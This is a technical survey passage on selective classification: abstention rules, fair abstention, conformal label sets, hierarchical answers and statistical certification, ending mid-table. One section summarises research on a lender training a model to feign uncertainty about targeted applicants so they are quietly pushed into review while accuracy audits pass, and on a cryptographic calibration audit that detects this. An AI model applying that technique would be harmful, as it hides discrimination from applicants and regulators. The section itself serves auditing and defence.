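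Whether a high abstention rate is a disadvantage depends on what happens when the classifier abstains. A student who gets a teacher's attention may be better off than one who gets a prediction, but a loan applicant who waits months for a review may be worse off than one who is quickly rejected.

Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, offer two guarantees for tasks with two labels. The first concerns costs that change after training. They train one predictor whose probabilities are accurate on average within many overlapping parts of the population, then use each probability to calculate whether answering or abstaining has the lower expected cost. If the costs change, they can redo this calculation without retraining the predictor. Abstaining may have a different cost for each label. Suppose an error costs 1, and an abstention costs 0.3 if the true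 label is positive and 0.1 if it is negative. If p is the probability of a positive label, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.2p for abstaining, p for answering "negative" and 1 − p for answering "positive". The classifier should therefore abstain when p is between 0.125 and 0.75.

A selective omnipredictor can abstain, and for any costs in a broad family, its expected cost is at most slightly higher than the lowest that a chosen class of simpler models could achieve with any abstention rule. In a test on 10,000 artificial examples where every abstention cost 0.2, the omnipredictor answered 53 per cent of the inputs at an average cost of 0.139. A decision tree trained for that abstention cost answered only 4 per cent, at an average cost of 0.194. The tree was a weak competitor, since abstaining on every input would have cost an average of 0.2.

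The second guarantee applies to groups that the designer must list in advance and that may overlap. The classifier makes few errors overall, and in each group it abstains only slightly more often than the best error-free selective classifier from the chosen class would. Abstention rates can still differ between groups. If the best such classifier has to abstain on 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, the guarantee permits the same difference.

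It is also weak for small groups, because Casacuberta and Kanade measure the permitted excess as a share of the whole population. If the excess is 1 per cent of the population and a group makes up 2 per cent, the classifier may abstain on an additional half of that group.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises confidence-based abstention for its effect on small subgroups, which often have too little data for a confident prediction. Its method draws on the broader group each subgroup belongs to. The method abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for the subgroup, so a shortage of data alone does not cause a refusal. This reduces refusals, but it could produce wrong answers for a small subgroup that differs from the broader group.

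### Refusals disguised as uncertainty

Outsiders can force a classifier to refuse, but so can its operator, even when the classifier is not really uncertain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators' attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and puts them through a review demanding enough that many give up. Its records then show few outright rejections.

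The researchers show how to build such a model by training it normally on most cases, but towards nearly even probabilities on the targeted ones, with a small advantage for the correct label. With two labels and an advantage of 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the correct label and 0.4 for the other. If the lender abstains whenever the highest probability is below 0.7, it will send nearly all of the targeted applicants to review. The model still ranks the correct label first, so an auditor who checks only its accuracy will find nothing wrong.

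The manipulation does leave a trace in the model's calibration, because the model is right more than 60 per cent of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.6. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions at each level of confidence. In four tests, it roughly doubled or tripled while accuracy for the targeted cases hardly changed:

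| Task and targeted cases | Accuracy on targeted cases, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Time to check one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 333 seconds |
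| Objects in photographs: willow trees | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | Under 333 seconds |

A lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, and could report false confidence scores if the auditor simply asked for them. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the auditor learns only whether the model passes the audit. The lender first commits to a model, so that it cannot substitute another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the predictions for the auditor's test examples, and that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays below an agreed limit at every level of confidence.

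Checking 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes for the loan model and, by the researchers' estimate, almost four days for the age model. The test examples also have to include enough of the targeted people, because the audit can only detect a gap in the cases it covers. A lender can make the manipulation harder to detect by lowering the model's confidence less, but this also makes it harder to separate the targeted applicants from the rest.

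Models can be poorly calibrated for innocent reasons, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as grounds for further investigation rather than proof of bad intent. The audit covers only the confidence scores, so passing it does not prove fair treatment. A lender with few records of some group could be honestly uncertain about its members, pass the audit, and still send most of them to a review that takes months.

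## Giving a less precise answer

A refusal discards any partial information the classifier has about an input, so a driver who receives a blurred image has to interpret it without help from the classifier. A less precise answer can be a set of labels, such as "amber or red" for a traffic light. If the labels have been grouped into broader categories in advance, the answer can also be a category, such as "dog" when the breed is unclear.

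### Sets of labels

A set-valued classifier gives its whole plausible set as the answer. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, judge such a classifier by its set coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label, and its average size, which is the expected number of labels in the set. Because a classifier that always lists every label has 100 per cent set coverage but is useless, they fix a minimum set coverage, 1 − α, and look for the classifier that meets it with the smallest average size.

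Set coverage differs from coverage, which is the share of inputs that a selective classifier answers. Suppose a reader gives a single colour for 70 of 100 images and is right on 68 of them. For the other 30 it gives two colours, and the true colour is one of the two in 27 cases. Its set coverage is 95 per cent and its average set size is 1.3. If the operator counts only single colours as answers, the reader's coverage is 70 per cent and its selective risk is 2.9 per cent.

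### Which labels to include

Suppose the designer knows the true probabilities. Adding a label to the set for an input x increases the size by one and the chance of including the truth by p(y | x). The most economical way to reach a target is to add the most probable labels first, across all inputs. If a classifier listed a label with a probability of 0.10 for one image but omitted a label with a probability of 0.30 for an equally common image, swapping the two would raise the set coverage and leave the average size unchanged. The best classifier therefore uses one threshold for all inputs,

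S(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t},

where t is the value that the true label's probability reaches on a share 1 − α of the inputs.

Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, reach the same rule from prices. If missing the true label costs 1 and every label listed costs λ, the expected cost of a set S is

1 + Σ (λ − p(y | x)), summed over the labels y in S.

Adding a label lowers the cost only if the label's probability exceeds λ. For the blurred signal, with λ = 0.10, the cost is 0.30 for green alone, 0.28 for green and amber, and 0.30 for all three colours.

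Many systems instead return a fixed number of labels, such as the five most probable. This wastes labels on clear inputs. For example, a clear image might have label probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and an equally common ambiguous one 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Always listing the two most probable labels misses the correct one 15.5 per cent of the time. Listing one label for the clear image and three for the ambiguous one gives the same average size but misses the correct label 1 per cent of the time. Lorieul and colleagues prove that sets of varying size are never worse than sets of fixed size when the probabilities are known exactly.

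### Split conformal calibration

A real classifier only estimates the probabilities, so the designer needs another way to find the threshold. Split conformal calibration uses n labelled examples held out from training. For each example, the designer records the probability the classifier gave the true label, and sorts these values from highest to lowest. The threshold is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

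Suppose there are nine calibration images, and the probabilities of their true colours are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.64, 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03. The blurred signal has a probability of 0.80 for green, 0.12 for amber and 0.08 for red:

| Target set coverage | Position | Threshold | Set for the blurred signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 0.81 | Empty |
| 70% | 7th | 0.37 | Green |
| 80% | 8th | 0.10 | Green, amber |
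| 90% | 9th | 0.03 | Green, amber, red |
| 95% | 10th | None | Every colour, for every image |

The method works if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten images is equally likely. The new image's true colour is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, so it falls in the top eight with 80 per cent probability. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, although the sets will then be larger than necessary. The 80 per cent is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new images. With only nine calibration images, there is about a one-in-five chance that the threshold produces sets that contain the true colour less than 70 per cent of the time.

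The set in the first row is empty because the classifier minimises the average set size. If it only has to include the true label half the time, it can do so on the clear images and list no labels for the blurred one. An empty set therefore does not mean that the signal has no colour, though in practice it may also indicate an input that fits none of the classes.

Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for empty sets. The simpler one fills each empty set with an ordinary classifier's answer. If 3 per cent of inputs have empty sets, the average set size is then at most 0.03 labels above the smallest that any classifier without empty sets could achieve. But this hides the doubt about those inputs. The other gradually lowers the thresholds until no set is empty, adding as few labels as possible, and can reveal further ambiguous inputs.

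### Broader categories

When there are thousands of classes, a list of plausible ones may be too long to read. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) uses a hierarchy in which each category contains more specific ones. "Dog" and "animal" are both correct for a Labrador, and so is "entity", the top category, which contains everything. A category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. "Entity" is always correct, so the method rewards specific answers.

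The reward is the information gain in bits, log₂ of the number of classes minus log₂ of the number in the chosen category, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Their algorithm, DARTS, adds a bonus λ for being right at any level, and chooses the category with the highest

(information gain + λ) × probability.

Suppose there are four breeds of dog and four of cat. For one picture, the classifier gives the most likely breed a probability of 0.50 and dogs as a whole 0.95. Naming the breed gains 3 bits, "dog" gains 1 and "entity" none. With no bonus, the breed scores 1.5 and "dog" 0.95, so the classifier names the breed. With a bonus of 2, the breed scores 2.5, "dog" 2.85 and "entity" 2, so it answers "dog". It would answer "entity" only if the bonus exceeded 19. DARTS searches for the bonus at which accuracy on held-out images meets the designer's target.

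On a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, an ordinary classifier named the right class for 41.5 per cent of the images. With a target accuracy of 90 per cent, DARTS named a class for 28 per cent, gave an intermediate category for 55 per cent and answered "entity", which amounts to a refusal, for 17 per cent. When the researchers removed five classes from the training data of a smaller collection, the ordinary classifier was always wrong on images of them, but DARTS often gave a correct broader category.

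Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, start from a cut-off on confidence. Their Climbing rule takes the most probable class and moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a category whose probability meets the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would also answer "dog" in the example. They measure specificity (which they call hierarchical coverage) as

1 − log(classes in the category) / log(all classes),

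which is 1 for a breed, one third for "dog" and 0 for "entity".

They compared this rule with ordinary abstention on 1,115 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The rule reduced the area under the curve of risk against specificity by 15 per cent on average, and by 24 per cent for six classifiers of plants and animals. One of the ImageNet models was wrong on 13 per cent of images when it always named a class. With a cut-off of 0.77, it was wrong on 4 per cent, and its average specificity was 0.8.

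Goren and colleagues choose the cut-off by a method based on split conformal calibration. For each of 5,000 calibration images, they find the lowest cut-off that makes the answer correct, sort these values and read off the one at the required position. On the same 1,115 models, this came closer to the target accuracy than DARTS, and it kept more detail when the target was strict:

| Target accuracy | Distance from target, DARTS | Distance from target, Climbing | Specificity, DARTS | Specificity, Climbing |
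|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 points | 0.02 points | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 points | 0.02 points | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 points | 0.02 points | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.40 points | 0.02 points | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Even with the better method, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent leaves about a quarter of the possible specificity.

Raising the cut-off under the Climbing rule cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, because every category above a correct class is also correct. Other rules lack this property. Suppose the signal reader's hierarchy groups amber and red as "not green", and an image has probabilities of 0.40 for green, 0.35 for red and 0.25 for amber. A rule that chooses the most specific category above the cut-off gives "green" at a cut-off of 0.39 and "not green" at 0.50. If the signal is green, the more cautious setting introduces an error. With the same change in cut-off,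 the Climbing rule would go from "green" to no answer.

But a fixed hierarchy can leave out a suitable answer. For the blurred signal and a cut-off of 0.90, the Climbing rule starts at green, which has a probability of only 0.80, and moves straight to the top. "Green or amber" has a probability of 0.92, but it isn't a category in this hierarchy. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) presents one algorithm that keeps to single categories and another that relaxes this restriction, which produces smaller sets but requires a harder search. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build sets from categories at several levels while keeping a guarantee on set coverage. In its preliminary user study, such sets matched people's preferences better.

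### What a partial answer is worth

To compare a classifier that gives sets of labels with one that gives single labels, an evaluator has to decide how much credit a set deserves. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá proposed utility-discounted accuracy, in which a correct single label earns 1 and any answer that excludes the true label earns 0. With no reward for caution, a two-label set that contains the true label earns 0.5, because a random pick between the two would be right half the time. A cautious user may prefer a certain 0.5 to a coin toss between 0 and 1, so two common settings raise the credit to 0.65 or 0.80.

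If there are only two labels, listing both is the same as abstaining, and it always earns the chosen credit. A credit of 0.65 is therefore equivalent to Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.35, and a credit of 0.80 to a cost of 0.20. With a credit of 0.5, listing both labels never beats giving only the more probable one.

The score does not account for what the labels mean. For the blurred signal, "green" has an expected score of 0.80. "Green or amber" has a 0.92 probability of containing the truth, so its expected score is 0.736 even at the most generous setting. The score therefore favours "green", the highest-cost answer in the cost table.

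It also gives equal credit to every correct pair of colours, although a train can brake for "amber or red" but can do little with "green or red". Suppose no driver is available, and the train takes the action with the lowest worst-case cost in the table:

| Answer | Action | Worst-case cost | Credit if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Stop | 5 | None |
| Green or red | Stop | 5 | 0.5, 0.65 or 0.80 |
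| Amber or red | Stop | 3 | 0.5, 0.65 or 0.80 |
| Green or amber | Slow down | 2 | 0.5, 0.65 or 0.80 |

"Green or red" leaves the train no better protected than no answer at all.

Hierarchies have the same weakness, because they usually group things by kind rather than by what people should do about them. In a favourable example from Goren and colleagues, a classifier gives a brain scan a probability of 0.33 for each of three malignant tumours. Ordinary abstention would withhold an answer, but "malignant" has a probability of 0.99, which is enough for doctors to act quickly. However, a mushroom classifier that cannot tell an edible species from a poisonous one might answer only "mushroom", which is correct but doesn't help someone decide whether to eat it. DARTS accepts any non-negative reward in place of information gain, so a designer could give "mushroom" no reward and "poisonous mushroom"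 a high one, provided the hierarchy contains a category for poisonous mushrooms.

### Building sets around actions

Kiyani and colleagues' proof justifies the worst-case rule for someone who wants a guaranteed limit on harm. They also work out which sets of labels that person should receive. For a required probability, their method finds the action with the best guarantee. The set contains the labels for which that action meets the guarantee, rather than simply the most probable labels.

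Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.85 for green, 0.08 for red and 0.07 for amber, and the guarantee must hold with a probability of at least 0.90. Listing the most probable labels first gives the set "green or red", which has a probability of 0.93, and the worst-case rule then stops the train at a cost of up to 5. The lowest cost ceiling that holds with a probability of at least 0.90 is 10 for answering green, 2 for amber and 5 for red. The method therefore answers amber, with the set "green or amber", which has a probability of 0.92. It leaves red out of the set, although red is more probable than amber, because including it would raise amber's ceiling above 2.

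The required probability can also vary between inputs, as long as the average is at least 1 − α. For the blurred signal, raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.92 increases the ceiling from 0 to 2, and raising it to 1 increases the ceiling to 5. Another image may allow the same increase in probability with a smaller rise in the ceiling, in which case the method raises the probability for that image first. In the X-ray test, Kiyani and colleagues found that sets built this way gave better guarantees than three standard methods at every α they tried, and also had a higher average utility.

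This case for sets holds only if the designer knows the cost table, the calibration examples are exchangeable with future inputs, and the decision maker wants a ceiling on cost that holds with a stated probability. Calibrated probabilities are a better choice for someone who wants the lowest average cost. These sets also share a weakness with the simpler ones, in that the cost of a mistake about an excluded label has no effect on the choice.

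### When the average hides a failure

The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input. Suppose a reader's sets contain the true colour for 99 per cent of 900 clear images and 60 per cent of 100 foggy ones. Overall coverage is 95.1 per cent, which meets a 95 per cent target. But two in five of the sets for foggy images omit the true colour, so a driver in fog would be wrong to trust them.

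The same problem can affect a rare class. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with one measurement and two classes, in which 95 per cent of cases belong to the first class. The measurements follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that always lists the more probable class has a set coverage of 96 per cent overall, but it includes the true label for 99 per cent of the common class and only 32 per cent of the rare one. If the rare class were red signals, the reader would omit red for about two thirds of them. Sadinle and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each class so that the set coverage within that class meets a target.

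Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous measurements and without assumptions about the data, the only way to extend the guarantee to every individual input is to list every label every time. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave guarantees for each true label and each action to future work. They expect most of their results to carry over to groups of inputs that the designer defines in advance.

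The railway could, for example, calibrate clear and foggy images separately, but each group would then need enough labelled examples of its own. With a 95 per cent target, the required position in the sorted list exists only if the group has at least 19 examples. With only 18 foggy images, the reader would have to answer "green, amber or red" whenever there was fog.

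## How well selective classifiers work and what it takes to certify them

An operator who wants single answers instead of sets of labels needs to know how many a classifier can give at an acceptable error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early answer for image networks. Their method takes a trained network and a desired error rate, and refuses enough inputs to keep the error rate on the rest below that level with high probability. On ImageNet, it guaranteed a top-5 error of 2 per cent, with a probability of 99.9 per cent, while answering almost 60 per cent of inputs. Under top-5 error, an answer is right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, which is a much easier test than naming the right class.

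Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tried a cut-off on a harder task. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, received up to 18 frames from each video clip and answered 300 questions with five options each. It also reported its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1:

| Confidence required | Coverage | Selective risk |
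|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

A cut-off of 0.71 reduced the error rate by more than half, but it also meant refusing over a third of the questions. The last row is based on 52 answers, one of which was wrong. The model mostly reported a few round values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the operator had few useful cut-offs to choose from. Raising the cut-off from 0.83 to 0.92 reduced coverage from 63 to 17 per cent.

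### The gap from an ideal classifier

The usual benchmark is an ideal classifier, like the oracle described earlier, that answers every input it would get right before any it would get wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives this classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage. If its accuracy is a when it answers everything, it makes no errors up to a coverage of a. Beyond that, every additional answer is wrong, so its accuracy at a higher coverage c is a/c. For example, if a is 60 per cent, it could answer 60 per cent of inputs without error, or 80 per cent with an accuracy of 75 per cent.

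In the video test, the model was right on 226 of the 300 questions. An ideal version would answer those 226 and refuse the rest. At a cut-off of 0.71, the actual model answered 191 questions and got 18 of them wrong.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective-classification gap as the difference between ideal and actual accuracy at a given coverage. For the ten invented predictions in the earlier risk-coverage example, the gap is 33 percentage points at 30 per cent coverage, because one of the three most confident answers is wrong. It falls to 17 points at 60 per cent coverage and to zero at 80 per cent. The gap averages 10.9 points over all coverage levels, which is the part of the area under the risk-coverage curve caused by imperfect ranking.

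No real classifier can always close this gap. Suppose a reader answers green for all 200 of the indistinguishable railway signals, 10 of which are red. An ideal version would refuse exactly those 10, but no confidence score computed from the images could separate them from the other 190.

### Sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources. The examples here apply them to the signal reader:

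| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | A green and a red signal produce the same blurred image | Nothing, as long as the reader has only that image |
| A model too simple for the task | The reader cannot learn how glare changes the colour of a lamp | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking errors | The reader is more confident about some wrong readings than about some right ones | A better confidence score |
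| Small samples | The operator chose the cut-off using only a few images | More test examples |
| Imperfect training and changed conditions | The railway installs a new type of lamp | Longer training, or data from the new conditions |

If an operator uses m examples to choose a cut-off for a target coverage c, the coverage in use typically differs from c by about √(c(1 − c)/m). For a target of 90 per cent, that is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

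The paper presents the sources as an "error budget", a sum of terms that is at least as large as the gap. The sources overlap, so they work better as a checklist. Noise and the model's limits together account for every error among the answers, which is enough to cover the gap without ranking errors. The paper's formula for the model's limits also fails in some cases. Suppose the inputs all look alike and a classifier answers "yes" to every one, although "yes" is right only 10 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent coverage its gap is 90 points, but the terms add up to only 10 because the term for the model's limits is zero.

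The experiments vary one source at a time. The first used artificial points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Adding noise lowered accuracy across the curve, and a small neural network came closer to the ideal than logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. Larger networks also came closer to the ideal on two collections of photographs, one of everyday objects and one of cars. To study noise in real images, Rabanser and Papernot selected the images whose labels people disagreed about most, and again found lower accuracy on them.

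They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge covers school science and MMLU a wide range of academic subjects. The larger model had a smaller average gap on both, which they take as evidence that greater capacity reduces the gap. But a more accurate model would have a smaller gap even if it refused questions at random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies software that identifies molecules, uses random refusal as a baseline for this kind of comparison. A classifier with accuracy a that refuses at random has an average gap of −a ln a, and this makes it possible to separate the two effects:

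| Test and model size | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap with random refusal | Actual gap as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 11.4 points | 32.4 points | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 9.1 points | 25.7 points | 35% |
| MMLU, 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 10.7 points | 30.8 points | 35% |
| MMLU, 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 8.2 points | 21.9 points | 37% |

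The share hardly changes, so the larger model made fewer errors but was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong.

The smaller model's average gap was 1.8 points on the quarter of MMLU questions that Rabanser and Papernot classed as easiest and 31.6 points on the quarter they classed as noisiest. Random refusal never produces an average gap above 36.8 points, whatever the accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions. Noise may not be the only cause, because the researchers sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on them, and disagreement can also mean that a question is hard but has a definite answer.

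### Recalibration and reordering

Designers often try to improve a selective classifier by recalibrating it. Most simple methods rescale its confidence scores to match its accuracy without changing their order, so the classifier still refuses the same inputs at any given coverage.

Suppose recalibration lowers the six highest confidences among the ten invented predictions from 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81 to 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58. An operator who wants six answers now sets the cut-off at 0.58 instead of 0.81. The classifier answers the same six inputs as before, and the third is still wrong.

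Recalibration does matter to an operator who sets the cut-off by weighing abstentions against errors. If an abstention is a quarter as bad as an error, the classifier should answer under Chow's rule whenever its probability of being right is at least 0.75. It would answer six inputs with the original confidences but only three with the recalibrated ones. Recalibration therefore helps the operator choose a point on the risk-coverage curve, but it doesn't change the curve.

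Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by the same number, T. With two classes this cannot change the order of the inputs, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example:

| Raw scores for the three classes | Highest probability, T = 1 | Highest probability, T = 3 |
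|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has one leading class and two equal rivals, while the second is nearly a tie between two classes, with a distant third. The classifier is more confident about the first input at T = 1 and about the second at T = 3. But in the image tests, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate and left the gap largely unchanged. Histogram binning, another common method, can even make refusals worse. It gives the same confidence to all answers within a broad band, so the classifier can no longer rank those answers and has to choose at random which ones to refuse.

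To choose better which inputs to refuse, a classifier needs new information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot had the most success with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Averaging the networks' probabilities lowers the confidence of answers on which they disagree, even if each network gives its own answer a high probability.

They also trained a small second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the first one's own confidence does, the order can be improved. On the simplest of three image collections, the second network's advantage hardly grew during training for any method. On the other two, it grew a lot for ordinary and temperature-scaled networks but stayed about the same for ensembles. The test measured how much the advantage changed after the first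 round of training, not how large it was, so it does not prove that the ensembles' order was nearly ideal.

Models that write captions pose a further problem because they have no fixed list of possible outputs to assign probabilities to. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) score each caption with a second model, which turns images and sentences into lists of numbers. Their system finds similar images in a reference collection and averages the numbers for those images' captions. It accepts a new caption if the caption's numbers are close to this average, and closer than those of similar but wrong captions. The researchers report better results than with several other scores. The method needs no retraining, so it also works with models that an operator cannot modify.

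### Summarising the curve in one number

Researchers usually compare confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends this measure over an older one, the area under the ROC curve. The latter is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, so it can favour a poor classifier whose errors are easy to detect from their confidence scores over an accurate one whose few errors are hard to detect. The area under the risk-coverage curve reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

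*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to confident errors. An error raises the selective risk at every coverage level from its own position onwards, and raises it most at low coverage, where the risk is averaged over few answers. In the ten invented predictions, the wrong answer in third place contributes 14.3 of the area's 22.2 points, almost two thirds, although it is only one of four errors. Moving it to first place would raise the area to 37.2 points, but the selective risk for an operator who answers 80 per cent of inputs would stay at 25 per cent.

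The paper's alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs, including the refused ones. The area under the new curve is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy without refusals and AUROC is the ROC measure. The second term is the smallest area possible at that accuracy, and the first is the penalty for a bad order. In the example, a right answer outranks a wrong one in 19 of 24 possible pairs, so the area is (5/24) × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.05 + 0.08, or 13 per cent. Moving the confident error to first place raises this to only 15 per cent.

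Generalised risk is less useful for setting a cut-off, because a classifier can bring it to zero by refusing every input. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports both the area under the risk-coverage curve and the coverage that each score achieves at a target error rate. The coverage figure is closer to what an operator needs to know.

### How cut-offs behave when inputs change

All these measures describe only the data used to compute them. When Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital, the gap grew. The networks made more high-confidence errors, which a cut-off cannot filter out.

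Ortiz's study had a milder result. He repeated the video test with six frames per clip instead of 15 to 18, and left the cut-off at 0.71:

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a cut-off | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Error rate with the cut-off | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Coverage with the cut-off | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Average reported confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |

The error rate among the answers held steady, and the system refused 30 more questions. It preserved safety by giving up availability, as a designer would hope.

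Ortiz nevertheless regards the result as a failure, because the model lost two thirds of its frames while its reported confidence fell by only 3 per cent. But confidence should follow accuracy, which fell by only about 4 percentage points, so many of the missing frames evidently added little. In his example, the model answered a question about two dogs correctly with a confidence of 1.00 and then, with fewer frames, wrongly with a confidence of 0.70. With the cut-off of 0.71, the model would have withheld the wrong answer.

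Another of his tests provides better evidence of overconfidence. In a separate run, he calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the five answer letters, instead of using the confidence it reported. When the model was given frames from only the first half of each clip, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3 per cent, but its average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With one model and 300 questions, a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

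### The binomial test

Even when nothing changes, a low error rate on a sample could be luck. A certificate limits this risk, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee. Priye and colleagues use an exact binomial test, a standard method for proportions. Suppose the target precision is 90 per cent, so at most 10 per cent of the answers may be wrong. The operator fixes the classifier and its cut-off, collects new examples that the classifier answers, and counts the errors. The operator then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 10 per cent. This calculation uses the same sum that sets the thresholds in hierarchical Neyman-Pearson classification. The classifier passes if the result is at most 5 per cent, so a classifier whose true error rate is 10 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

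Priye and colleagues are mainly interested in the opposite risk, that a good classifier fails. Availability in their sense, the chance of passing, depends on the number of examples and the true error rate:

| Answered examples | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 6% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 5% |
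| 179 | 11 | 81% | 11% |

With fewer than 29 examples, even a classifier that makes no errors cannot pass. With 179 examples, the test allows 11 errors. A classifier that errs 5 per cent of the time makes about nine on average, so it passes about four times in five. A classifier that errs 9 per cent of the time also meets the target, but it makes about 16 errors on average and usually fails.

Ortiz's system would fail this test for 90 per cent precision at the cut-off of 0.71, because it made 18 errors in 191 answers and the test would allow only about 12. It would pass for a target of 85 per cent, provided that somebody had chosen the cut-off before looking at these answers.

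Operators can compare several cut-offs without weakening the guarantee if they fix the order of the tests in advance. Priye and colleagues test a planned cut-off first, then lower it step by step until a test fails. The classifier then uses the last cut-off that passed.

### Certifying many groups

Because a good average can hide a group with many errors, an operator may want a separate certificate for each type of patient, or for each tool that an AI system can use. But more tests mean more chances for a bad group to pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of a false certificate at 5 per cent, Priye and colleagues divide this allowance equally. With fifty groups, each test may pass a bad group only 0.1 per cent of the time, and therefore needs more examples. For an availability of 80 per cent per group, the requirements are:

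| Groups | True error rate | Answered examples per group | Answered examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of examples needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, although the total soon becomes large. The true error rate has a much larger effect on the number needed. Telling a rate of 9 per cent apart from the 10 per cent limit takes about thirty times as many examples as telling a rate of 5 per cent apart from it.

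Even with these totals, ten of the fifty groups on average fail to get a certificate, because availability is 80 per cent for each group. If the groups' results are independent, the chance that all fifty pass is about one in 70,000.

The totals also count only answered examples, so if the classifier answers half of its inputs, the operator has to collect about twice as many. Priye and colleagues describe a classifier that answers half of its inputs, always correctly. A sample of 58 inputs contains 29 answers on average, just enough for a certificate. But the number of answers varies from sample to sample, so the chance of a certificate is only about 55 per cent.

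### Results in four applications

Priye and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, this time with a 10 per cent allowance for false certificates. In the first, a language model called software tools, and the groups were four categories of tool. The second was a filter for toxic comments, with five types of toxicity. The others classified skin lesions into seven types and recommended films from 18 genres. Certified coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier can answer under a certificate. The last column uses the formula for an ideal classifier, and so shows how much coverage would be possible if the confidence score never made a mistake:

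| Task | Accuracy without refusals | Certified coverage, 80% target, one group | Same, all groups separate | Certified coverage, 90% target, one group | Same, all groups separate | Ideal coverage at 90% precision |
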